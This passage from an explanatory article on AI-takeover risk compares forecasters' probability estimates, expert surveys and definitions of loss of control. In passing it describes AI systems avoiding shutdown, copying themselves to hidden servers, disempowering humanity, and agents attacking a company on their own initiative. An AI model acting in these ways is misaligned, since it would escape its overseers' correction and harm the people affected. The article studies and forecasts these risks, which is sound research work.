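| Catastrophe | 95% | 85% | 40% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | About 3% | 1% |

Multiplying the superforecasters' medians for the first three premises gives a 42% chance that all three are true, compared with 21% on Carlsmith's figures. Their lower overall estimate comes entirely from the last three premises, above all disempowerment, which they thought was one-eighth as likely as he did.

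However, their other answers suggest that their 5% may be too low. The product of all six medians is about 0.2%, one-fifth of the 1% they gave for the overall risk. The medians don't have to multiply to the overall estimate, but people may also forget to assume that the earlier premises are true when they estimate a later one. Somebody who forgot to assume that AIs had already caused $1 trillion of damage would probably put the chance of disempowerment too low.

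Carlsmith became somewhat less confident in his own view after seeing these forecasts, but did not move far towards them. He hadn't found the written arguments very persuasive, and the superforecasters had less of a track record on such long-term questions. He also pointed out that whether permanent disempowerment counts as a catastrophe is largely a matter of ethics.

### Why sceptical and concerned forecasters disagree

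To find out why forecasters disagree so much, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were sceptical of the risk and 11 who were concerned about it in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) later published the study as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were all experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and by others in the effective altruism movement. The institute chose the two groups because they disagreed, so the size of the gap between them doesn't show how divided experts are in general.

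After eight weeks of reading and discussion, the sceptics' median estimate of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 had moved from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. The participants could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main reason they still disagreed. Both groups also expected powerful AI. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100.

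The institute identified four disagreements that mattered:

- how long it will take for AI to far exceed humans in every relevant field;
- how often AIs will develop goals that might lead to human extinction;
- whether killing everyone would remain difficult for an advanced AI;
- how well society will respond to the danger.

Every disagreement except the one about goals affects whether a takeover attempt would succeed. But a successful takeover need not kill everyone. The study defined existential catastrophe as either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. A permanent AI takeover that kept a billion people working in a flourishing economy would not have counted, so a sceptic could put the chance of catastrophe at 0.12% and still think takeover much more likely.

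The participants' other answers suggest that some of them did. The institute asked when AI would replace humans as the main force that determines the future, with as much power over people as people have over other species. The sceptics' median answer was 2450 and the concerned group's was 2045. The question includes cases in which people hand over power willingly and are glad they did, so the answers are not forecasts of a takeover. But they show that the sceptics doubted the speed of the change more than its possibility.

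The groups also had different ideas of what usually happens. The sceptics started from the observation that the world tends to change slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of large animals after humans arrived. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, but said that demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their minds. One of the best tests the participants found was whether METR or a similar group would report by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. But the institute calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant only slightly on average, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

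### Surveys about losing control

More recent surveys are much larger, but the main ones don't separate success from the other steps. AI Impacts, a research group, regularly asks people who publish at leading AI conferences how likely it is that progress in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". It ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%. The median in 2023 was 5%.

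A researcher could answer 10% because takeover looks easy but AIs are unlikely to want it, or because AIs are likely to want it but would usually fail. The question also combines extinction with disempowerment and doesn't require that an AI end up in control, so it could include people using AI to wipe each other out.

The wording also affects the answers. In 2023 AI Impacts asked some researchers about the same outcome caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". Their median answer was 10%, twice the median for the general question, even though the general question already covers that cause. AI Impacts acknowledges in its FAQ that framing affects answers, which is why it keeps asking similar questions in several ways.

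AI Impacts sent the latest survey to 19,874 addresses and analysed 1,580 responses. Portfolio notes that the sample probably contains too few people from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds people to survey. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face, who ignored her own invitation, suggests that junior researchers and people eager to be heard may be more likely to reply.

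Who is surveyed can change the result more than any recent event has. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that when organisers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience a slightly altered version of the question, the mean answer before the event was 50.5%. AI researchers had averaged 16.2% in 2023. People who attend a talk about existential risk are more likely than most to be worried about it already.

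Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which researchers answered "What worries you most about AI?" in their own words. Only 3% named existential risk, though a larger share worried about controlling or aligning future systems. This is consistent with the AI Impacts results, since someone can think there is a 10% chance of catastrophe and still worry more about harms that are already happening.

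The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed 111 national security professionals with support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger controls on advanced AI. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, 2026) lists the probability of loss-of-control scenarios among the survey's main subjects. Dozens of respondents put the chance of people losing control of AI at 10% or more, according to *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Almost half of the respondents had served in the Defense Department, so many would know a good deal about military defences, but they would not necessarily know more than others about what AI will be able to do.

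Losing control of an AI is also a broader idea than takeover. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines it as one or more AIs coming to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. An AI that had copied itself to thousands of hidden servers could meet this definition without having taken power. The report found that experts disagreed greatly about the chance of losing control within several years. Some considered it implausible and others likely. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) repeats this finding, and counts both people passively giving up control and AIs actively taking it as loss of control.

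### Disagreement and ignorance

We can't tell from these estimates whether the easy-takeover premise is true. No one has a record of correct forecasts about AI takeovers, and the estimates that isolate disempowerment all date from 2023 or earlier, before AI agents had attacked another company on their own initiative. In its *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Open Philanthropy asked only for "rough subjective probabilities" and admitted that the claims were imprecise.

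The estimates show where people who have read the same arguments disagree. With Carlsmith's probabilities for the other premises held fixed, Thorstad's figure for disempowerment gives a total risk of about 0.06% and Kokotajlo's gives about 12%. Thorstad and Kokotajlo can't both be well calibrated, and averaging their estimates wouldn't show who had the better reasons.

A single probability also doesn't show how much an expert knows. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, gives the example of a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. You might guess that the chance of rolling a star is one in three, based on the sides you've seen, but anywhere from one to four of the six sides could have a star.

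Lohn suggests splitting an estimate into the evidence that something will happen, the evidence that it won't, and ignorance. Someone who gives a 40% chance of disempowerment might assign 40% to evidence for it, 60% to evidence against it and nothing to ignorance. Someone else might reach the same estimate with 2% for, 3% against and 95% ignorance, because two-fifths of the evidence they have is for it. If new studies found that defences worked better than expected, the second person should be willing to change their estimate far more than the first.
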